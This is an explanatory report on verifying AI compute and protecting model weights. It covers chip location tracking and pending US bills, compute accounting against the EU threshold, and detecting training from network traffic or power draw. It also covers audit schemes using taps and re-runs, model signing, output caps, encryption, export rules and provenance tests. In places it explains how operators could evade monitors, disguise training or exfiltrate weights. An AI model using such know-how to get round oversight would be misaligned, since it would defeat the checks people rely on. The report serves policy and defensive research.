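In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the only source for the claim is Foster, who cosponsors the bill.

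Nvidia's own products partly support him. According to Exame, Reuters reported in December 2025 that the communication time between a chip and Nvidia's servers made it possible to estimate which country the chip was running in. Nvidia sells this capability to customers, so it can hardly call it infeasible. But these customers install the software themselves and want it to work. The trade group would have a stronger argument if it said that nobody has shown the method to work against smugglers who are trying to defeat it.

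Nvidia offers its Fleet Intelligence software free of charge. Inspectors, a secure registry and tamper-resistant chips would probably cost far more, and chipmakers, customers or taxpayers could have to pay for them. Inspectors can start work immediately, while Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods they survey to need years of research.

Customers also have reasons to dislike being tracked, because a registry would show how much computing capacity each company or government has and where it keeps it. Sastry and colleagues warn that this information could leak. Location checks based on signal delay are less intrusive than inspections because they may reveal only a chip's general area. Sastry and colleagues also suggest exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, which would spare people who own a single graphics card.

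Foreign buyers may worry more about their chips being disabled remotely than about being tracked. When lawmakers proposed building tracking devices into AI chips, Nvidia replied, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. This may reassure buyers who would otherwise turn to Chinese chips, but it also means Nvidia can do nothing remotely about a chip that turns up in Shanghai.

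### The Chip Security Act

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026, but Congress had not yet passed it. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. On December 4, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

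The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved requires a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips within a year of enactment. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits". This is looser than a requirement to verify location, which is how supporters often describe the bill. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional committee's statement describing it that way. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that the department may waive some of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

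In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. She has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because an operator who knows the date could bring in borrowed chips or remove chips that should not be there. The bill also limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. The Commerce Department could therefore satisfy the requirement with audits, and might have a weak legal basis for demanding better technology later.

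Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would rely on informants. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. People whose information leads to successful enforcement would receive 10–30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An employee who saw replica servers arrive could report them even if every label and signature was in order.

### Nvidia's software and export licences in late 2026

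Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling, since operators could decline to use it. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly made the software a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

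Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 processors. This is less than a quarter of the 466,000 chips Epoch AI believes smugglers had already moved into China. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a timetable for the requirement or said exactly how audits will check location. A shell company that buys servers only to resell them may also never install the software, so Nvidia will have to notice when chips it has shipped fail to appear in its data.

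The Trump administration allows Nvidia to sell the H200 to Chinese customers case by case, but not the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the same defence bill, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

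The Commerce Department has also extended licensing to chips that never enter China. Under a rule in force since November 19, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as a result. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who is renting a chip, which they cannot learn from a location check.

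## Accounting for what computing time is used for

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model for a company that could not legally buy the chip. The chip looks the same after either job, and even an inspector standing next to it while it runs can learn only a limited amount about the job. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring the training of large AI models, points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, with only the code and data differing.

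Regulators have therefore started with the amount of compute a developer uses to train a model, which is easier to measure than the compute's purpose.

### A balance sheet for compute

The compute that an owner's chips perform is:

compute = number of chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, about 10^15 FLOP for Nvidia's H100. Utilisation is the share of this speed that the chip reaches in practice, since it spends part of its time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 such chips perform in 30 days (2,592,000 seconds):

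10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet extra duties on safety testing and security.

In a year, 100,000 of these chips perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP. If auditors can explain 95% of that, the remaining 5% is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for six training runs at the EU threshold. Accountants at large plutonium plants have the same difficulty, because a small unexplained share of a large total can still be a significant amount.

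A gap of this size can easily arise. An operator that reports 40% utilisation when the true figure is 42% has left out about 5% of the work. Missing plutonium leaves a shortfall that auditors can measure at the end of the year, but computing time leaves no stock to measure. A chip used for undeclared training in January looks the same in February as one that stood idle.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest estimating the total computing done from outside, for example with power meters, and comparing it with the work the operator has declared. Auditors would need to know how much power a given job should draw on a given cluster of chips, and Baker and colleagues list this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

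Even a perfect total would show only how much training took place. Baker and colleagues note that someone still has to work out whether a limit on operations addresses the danger that worried policymakers. A fixed limit also becomes less useful as better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute.

### What cloud providers know

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which need to know who each customer is, how many chips it rented and for how long so they can bill it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks. An executive order from October 2023 had also called for developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

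Rental records are better at ruling out a large training run than at proving one. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a quarter of the EU threshold, so the provider can clear this customer without looking at its code. A customer who rents 10,000 chips may have crossed the threshold or only served chatbot users. Customers can also split their work among several providers, so regulators would have to combine the reports.

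Regulators can compare a provider's bills with what the customer declares, just as FSC's investigators compare a plywood maker's sales with its customers' purchases. This would expose a developer that understates its computing time. But if the developer owns its data centre, both figures come from the same company.

### Telling training from everyday use

Inspectors can learn more about how computing time is used without reading code, because training uses hardware differently from inference, the everyday use of a finished model. Groups of chips training a model work on different pieces of data and must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, while groups running inference handle separate requests and need to exchange almost nothing.

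*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in traffic between training and inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the corrections from one training step take up 1.34 TB. If a step lasts ten seconds, each group of chips has to send about 134 GB every second and receive as much. A group of 72 chips doing inference produces at most about 720,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, or 1.4 MB. Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic as inference.

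They found a similar gap when they monitored two machines with four chips in total. In their tests, a cap of 1 MB per second allowed the machines to generate text, images and video but kept a training run from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeds the cap, so the rules would have to allow for it. The cap withstood the basic evasion methods they tried, but training methods that need less communication could weaken it.

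Power consumption gives similar information. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned to recognize idling and inference and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with inference, and the median delay was three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

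A chip's current can therefore show what kind of work the chip is doing, but only while the work is running, and it can't show what the work is for. The test covered only one chip and a small model, and nobody had tuned the disguises to defeat the detector. The program must learn from a genuine recording of permitted work, and may fail without one.

If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day. However, they could ignore isolated alarms, because one alarm is not enough to estimate a rate and a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

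Measurements like these could help enforce a ban on all training in a particular data centre. If the rules allow some training runs and forbid others, inspectors also need to know what each run involved.

### Inspecting training records

Shavit proposes that chips save evidence of the training they take part in. The system would work in four steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. The operator stores the copy, and the software saves a hash of it for inspectors.
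2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the data in the order of use, the settings and full copies of the weights from various stages.
3. Inspectors draw chips at random from a directory of owners, much like the chip registry described earlier. They check each chip for tampering and ask the developer for the transcript that explains each hash.
4. A small cluster of computers that both sides trust re-runs a few short segments of the training, from one saved copy of the weights to the next. If the results are close enough, inspectors accept the transcript as genuine and check whether the run followed the rules.

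The developer cannot present a harmless model instead, because its weights would not match the hash.

Suppose the threshold is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as the EU's, and a developer secretly trains a model with twice that amount. Only snapshots from the second half of the run are incriminating, since the run was within the limit before then. The second half takes about 3,800 H100s running at full speed for 30 days. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip has a 3.8% chance of having been used in the second half. Each chip used then has a 95% chance of having saved at least one snapshot during that period, so about 3.6% of all the chips hold evidence. The chance that 63 inspections find at least one of them is 1 − 0.964^63, or about 90%.

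Shavit calculates how many inspections a year this takes for various thresholds, again assuming an owner of 100,000 chips and a run of twice the threshold.

| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s that perform this much in 30 days | Inspections a year for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (the training compute of GPT-3) | 120 | 24,300 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 990 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 3,800 | 771 |
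| 1.27 × 10^26 | 49,000 | 60 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they leave snapshots on more chips. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect runs near the EU threshold in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Shavit presents the system as a set of open research problems, and forged transcripts are probably the hardest. Researchers had already developed a method for proving who trained a model, and others had found ways to fool it. A developer under inspection is harder to guard against, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than it used on the training.

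One partial remedy is for developers to record a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know what weights a snapshot will contain. It's unclear how this could work when the training data depends on what the model does during training.

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knows of no simple way to distinguish this work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

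### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Newer designs rely less on the chips, because a government may not trust logging software on chips that a rival controls. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use external devices: network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes would be the quickest to set up, but how well they work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

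A network tap copies the traffic passing through a cable. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes placing taps on the cables that connect AI machines to the outside world. Each tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator stores the traffic and keeps a list of what each part was, such as the answer to a particular customer's request.

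Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching traffic into isolated computers on its own premises, which re-run the computation and compare the results. Inspectors learn only whether the records are accurate and whether the work followed the rules. The operator cannot tailor its records to the checks, because the hashes fix the records' contents before the inspectors choose which hashes to check.

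The chance of catching a dishonest operator depends on the share of its records that are false:

chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of checks)

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. As with serial numbers drawn from a chip registry, the total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

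For a large operator, 300 checks may be too few. One percent of what 100,000 chips perform in a year is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so an operator could pass all 300 checks while hiding a training run above the EU threshold. After 3,000 clean checks, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP is falsely recorded. This bound holds only if each record represents the same amount of compute. If some represent far more than others, inspectors should sample by computing time.

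Re-running the samples takes little compute. Cankaya gives the example of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, answered by a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Each weight takes about two operations per token, so the total is 2 × 10^11 × 6,000 × 3,200 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do this in under three hours.

However, random checks can test only the records that exist. If an operator secretly trains a model and keeps it inside the data centre, taps on the outside cables may have nothing to record. Inspectors then have to go back to accounting for the total computing time. They can calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and check that the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult to show with most methods of classifying chip activity.

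Taps on the cables between machines could reveal hidden training directly, but they have to handle far more traffic than taps on the data centre's outside connections. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between machines would cost about 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's price, compared with less than 0.01% for taps on the outside connections.

The German stock exchange already monitors its network with taps, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have prototyped taps for checking AI work. Rival governments would need a more elaborate device, because an operator could hide messages in the timing or addressing of its traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device that removes such messages and lets each side check the other's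 processors. They have not built it but expect a small team of engineers could make a demonstration model in a few months.

### Why an honest re-run can give a different result

Re-running a computation is conclusive only if an honest operator's results always match. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order can depend on the chip model, the software and the number of requests the chip is processing together.

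If inspectors accept results that nearly match, as they would under Shavit's design, an operator could blame a false record on rounding or hide information in the small differences.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of the variation in inference is predictable. With unmodified software on Nvidia chips, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as the weights, software, chip model, division of work and number of requests processed together stayed the same. Of these, only the number of requests changes during normal operation, so the operator has to log one extra number per step. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds partial results in whatever order they arrive.

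Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so inspectors don't need the operator's hardware. In tests on parts of a small language model, it exactly reproduced the intermediate results of four types of Nvidia chip. An earlier approach made results independent of the number of requests but slowed the chips by about 20%.

These tests covered only inference, which is a considerable gap because the EU threshold applies to training. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although fixed-order alternatives exist and some leading developers already prefer them. For now, inspectors who re-run training would probably have to accept approximate matches, which would leave room for cheating.

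### Keeping the operator's secrets

Re-running a computation requires the operator's model weights and its customers' requests. Companies may fear that inspectors will steal this data, and governments may fear the same of foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides would trust with such secrets "a tall order".

Cankaya replies that the two sides don't have to trust the same computers, because the operator, the inspectors and a third party would each bring their own. All the computers would re-run the same sample inside the operator's building. A result would leave the room only if the computers agreed on it, and the operator would see everything that went out. A dishonest inspector could still rig a computer to fail and read one bit of information from the failure, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

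This reply deals with much of the risk from inspectors, but the operator still has to store its customers' requests, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as inspectors may ask for them, which gives hackers more to steal. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt most companies and researchers.

Operators could use zero-knowledge proofs to convince inspectors that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it, even to the inspectors' computers. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, three chips could produce more than 300 proofs a day. But most such proofs reveal the model's architecture, which developers may want to keep secret, and the problem of producing one that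 exactly matches an AI chip's rounding is still unsolved.

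## Identifying and containing exact copies of model weights

The secret that an operator most wants to keep from inspectors is often the model's weights, which a thief can copy without taking anything away. Suppose a developer stores three copies of its weights and an intruder makes a fourth. By the formula that nuclear inspectors use for plutonium, the material unaccounted for is:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 3 + 0 − 0 − 3 = 0

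An inventory check would still find nothing missing if the intruder made a hundred copies. Better instruments can reduce the uncertainty at a plutonium plant, but they wouldn't help here because the count is already exact. Mass balance also fails, because copying a model doesn't use it up. A sawmill that sells more certified boards than its logs could yield will have a deficit in its books, but someone with one genuine copy of a model can supply any number of customers with genuine copies.

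Developers can instead help users check whether a file is an exact copy of the weights they released. They can also make the weights harder to take away, or useless on other people's chips.

### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, and a user needs to know that all of them are genuine. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format that covers them all with one signature. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of freely available software. Signing and checking take four steps:

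1. The developer's software calculates a hash of every file. Besides the weights, these may include settings, training data and the tokenizer, which splits text into fragments that the model can process.
2. The software lists the files with their hashes and signs the whole list with the developer's secret key.
3. The developer publishes the signed list as a separate file alongside the model.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature with the developer's public key. It then recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

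If someone has altered one of the files, its hash won't match the one in the developer's signed list. If the attacker changes the list to match, the developer's signature will no longer be valid for it. The attacker can sign the new list with a different key, but that signature will fail the check against the developer's public key.

The user therefore needs the right public key. An authority that users already trust can issue a certificate linking a key to a company. Signers can also use Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an identity confirmed by a login provider. A signer may issue its own certificate, but anybody can do that in any name, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage it.

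Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and claims in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* to be the first major model hub to offer signed models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, among the repositories that have adopted the signing format.

A "Signed" badge in Nvidia's catalogue means only that a signature exists. To check whether the downloaded files match it, the user has to fetch Nvidia's certificate and run the verification program. One model with the badge is a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. A successful check proves that Nvidia published these files, but the user still has to trust Nvidia's claim that the weights came from Meta.

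OpenSSF plans to let signers add statements to the list, such as the sources of the training data, the hardware used and compliance with particular rules. A body that certifies models could then sign the exact files it had approved, but it would still have to check the statements itself.

### Why an unsigned copy still runs

The OpenSSF format leaves the model's own files unchanged, so anyone can delete the signature and the weights will run as before. Signing protects users against altered models, but it doesn't protect developers against theft.

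Regulators might try to block stolen models by sending cloud providers the models' hashes and asking them to refuse any file that matches. But changing one weight from 0.125 to 0.126 gives the file a completely different hash, while the model's answers stay practically the same. A model with 70 billion weights can be changed in far too many ways for regulators to list every resulting hash.

A list of permitted models is harder to get around than a list of banned ones. If a data centre loads only files whose hashes are on the list, it will refuse an altered copy along with any other unapproved file. But honest customers would need a new approval each time they compressed a model or adapted it to their own data. Both lists also depend on the data centre's operator to enforce them, so a thief with his own chips can ignore them.

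A matching hash is very strong evidence that two files are identical. Hashes are usually 256 bits long, so the chance that an unrelated file has the same hash is 1 in 2^256, or about 1 in 10^77. If investigators find a matching file at a company that never had permission to hold it, the company cannot plausibly claim to have trained the model itself.

A hash match does not show who leaked the file, because all exact copies share one hash. A developer that licenses its weights to ten companies could give each company's copy its own hash by changing a few unimportant numbers before delivery, and record the ten hashes. The hash of an exact leaked copy would then point to one licensee. If the new holder changed another number, the hash would no longer match, and investigators would have to compare the weights themselves or the models' behaviour.

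### Limiting outgoing data

The weights of a large model take up far more space than the text it produces, so a developer can restrict outgoing data without shutting down the service. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting models against the most capable states, calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the "weight enclave", the isolated part of the network that holds the weights. The developer sets the limit according to the model's size, so that moving the weights out would take too long to be practical.

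The version of Llama 3.1 in Nvidia's catalogue takes up 131.43 GB. Suppose its developer caps outgoing data at 1.4 MB per second, which by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate is about the most text that a group of 72 chips can produce. The shortest time in which the file could leave is:

131,430 MB ÷ 1.4 MB per second ≈ 94,000 seconds, or 26 hours

The transfer would leave no capacity for customers' answers during those 26 hours, so somebody would presumably notice. If monitoring keeps hidden traffic below 1% of the cap, the transfer takes at least 109 days.

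A larger service needs a higher cap, because it sends out more answers, but the file stays the same size.

| Chips answering requests | Cap on outgoing data | Shortest transfer at the full cap | Shortest transfer at 1% of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.4 MB per second | 26 hours | 109 days |
| 720 | 14 MB per second | 2.6 hours | 11 days |
| 7,200 | 140 MB per second | 16 minutes | 26 hours |

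With 7,200 chips, the cap alone gives the developer almost no time to react. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore recommends reducing the amount of data that has to leave the enclave. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer can delete this text inside the enclave. If it makes up nine-tenths of the output, the developer can lower the cap to a tenth, which makes every time in the table ten times longer. A thief could get a compressed copy of the weights out faster, so the developer should base the cap on the smallest version that would still be useful to a thief.

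*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends another rule, under which the server may send a message only in reply to a request. Nobody could then get data out without sending requests, and the developer could check the identity of everyone who sends them. The paper combines this rule with a monitor that verifies the model's answers to detect data hidden in them.

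If all detection fails, the cap protects the weights only for a while, though *SL5 Standard for AI Security* presents it as a safeguard that holds even then. After 109 undetected days, the thief in the example has the whole file, so the developer has to discover the leak or replace the model before then. The cap also covers only network connections, so the building needs physical security as well.

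### Encryption tied to approved chips

Encryption can make a copy useless to anyone without the right hardware. The developer releases the key only to chips it has approved:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, so anyone who copies the file gets unreadable data.
2. A chip that needs to run the model sends an attestation of its identity and software.
3. The developer's key server verifies the signature and compares the statement with a list of approved chips and software. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.
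4. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the data centre's operator cannot read, and runs the model.

The encrypted file can be copied without limit, but only chips that have received a key can run it, and the key server records each one. As long as no one extracts the keys or the decrypted weights from the chips, the developer can again count the usable copies and knows where it sent the keys.

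But a typical decryption key is only 32 bytes long. At 1.4 MB per second, the weights in the example take 26 hours to leave, while the key takes about 23 millionths of a second. A cap on outgoing data therefore cannot protect the key, and security depends on the chip never revealing either the decryption key or the secret key it uses to sign attestations. Attestation also does not show that approved software is free of flaws.

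If an approved chip disappears, the developer can stop sending it keys. It cannot take back weights that somebody has already decrypted and saved.

Most customers don't need the weights. With a hosted service, they send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. The developer can block a customer who misuses the model, or correct a fault for everyone at once. But customers have to send the developer their data and accept that it may change or withdraw the model. A hospital that cannot accept this might prefer encrypted weights on approved chips in its own building. A hosted service also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains an imitation on the model's answers.

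### RAND's security levels

How much of this a developer needs depends on who might try to steal the weights. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers that the security should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
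| SL4 | The most capable states, in routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarises a report co-written by the company's chief executive that identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights. A developer that encrypts its files well but gives hundreds of employees access to the decrypted weights could still fall short of SL3. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects developers to confine them increasingly to data centres.

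Developers' public statements are hard to translate into these levels. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had activated its "ASL-3" security standard for Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, not RAND's SL3. A company's statement that it meets its own standard is also weaker evidence than an assessment by outsiders who have tested its defences.

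Companies probably wouldn't do enough on their own to reach SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it, arguing that AI models will make less well-funded attackers more dangerous.

Even perfect security for the weights would not protect a developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this know-how is spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A competitor that learns the methods can train a similar model from scratch, and because its weights will be different, their hash will not match the original's.

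### Published weights

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Users can run these open models on their own chips without sending data to anyone, and researchers can study the weights directly. Signatures are still useful because people often download open models from third parties and want to know that nobody has tampered with them.

Containment is no longer possible once the weights have been published. If the developer discovers a week later that the model has a dangerous ability, it can delete the file from its own website but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Any of them can put it back online. The developer of a hosted model could withdraw it or block dangerous requests the same day.

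This is a reason to test open models especially carefully before release. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August, citing people briefed on White House meetings, that the administration's voluntary framework for testing advanced AI covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The administration was not making the text public, so it is hard to judge whether it had a good reason to exclude open models.

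### The American export control on weights

In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought closed model weights under export control. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes the rule, which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to a broad set of countries. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, roughly what 100,000 H100s perform in a month at 40% utilisation. It also covered some weights that developers abroad had produced with chips based on American technology.

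Companies with headquarters in the United States and certain allied countries could move their weights without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo. The rule exempted open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, regardless of its training compute. Requiring a licence for such a closed model would have achieved little, since a foreign buyer could download a better open one for free. But each improvement in open models could then exempt more closed models.

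The control never worked in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the department still hadn't rescinded it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect and that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

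Exporters therefore had to decide whether to follow a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case and could change its mind.

The uncertainty ended on November 19, 2026, when the BIS rule on data centres that serve barred countries took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also removes most of the January 2025 rule, including the export category for model weights. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) also reports the rescission, but BIS's own announcement (2026) mentions only the restrictions on data centres.

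American export rules no longer single out model weights, although general restrictions, such as those on assisting foreign weapons programmes, may still apply. BIS is accepting public comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027.

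## Recognising models that have been altered or imitated

A hash can identify an exact copy of a model's weights, but many people who download a model alter it before they use it or pass it on. Some might hide the original model's identity, for reasons Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) explain in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. Training a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, while adapting a published one is cheap. A startup could adapt another company's model and claim to have trained it from scratch to avoid the terms of the licence. A model's origin also matters for safety, because a flaw in one model may have passed to every model built on it.

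### How developers make new models from old ones

- Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. It typically changes many weights by small amounts.
- Merging combines several models, for example by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other, it is 0.3 in the merged model.
- Compression makes a model smaller. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning removes parts of the model altogether. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B from a pruned version of Llama 3.1-8B.
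- Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher.

Fine-tuning, merging, compressing and distilling a model all produce a file with a new hash. After the first three, much of the original's structure survives in the new weights, where investigators can look for it. A distilled student may never have contained any of the teacher's weights, and may resemble the teacher only in how it answers.

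Investigators can compare two models' weights or their answers to chosen questions. They can also look for any mark the developer implanted before release.

### Comparing weights

Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to test whether two models started from the same random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of small processing units. A fine-tuned model inherits these units from the original, so the two models should have similar units in the same positions. Models with separate random starts have no reason to match in this way.

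The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. It then measures how well their positions agree:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of units. Suppose a layer has four units, and the test pairs units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of one model with units 2, 1, 3 and 4 of the other. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. This is weak evidence, because 4 of the 24 possible pairings, or 17%, give a correlation at least as high. This percentage is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, the p-value for two related models can be almost zero.

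Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models of the same design, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2.

A tester can set the false alarm rate by choosing how small a p-value must be to count as a match. To check this, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts. The lowest of 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual for that many.

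The test requires both models' weights, so an outsider who suspects a hosted service cannot use it. Its p-values are exact only for models of the same design. A second version can compare models of different designs, and it traced individual layers of Llama 3.2-3B to Llama 3.1-8B. This version has no mathematical guarantee, although its results for 141 unrelated pairs looked much like valid p-values.

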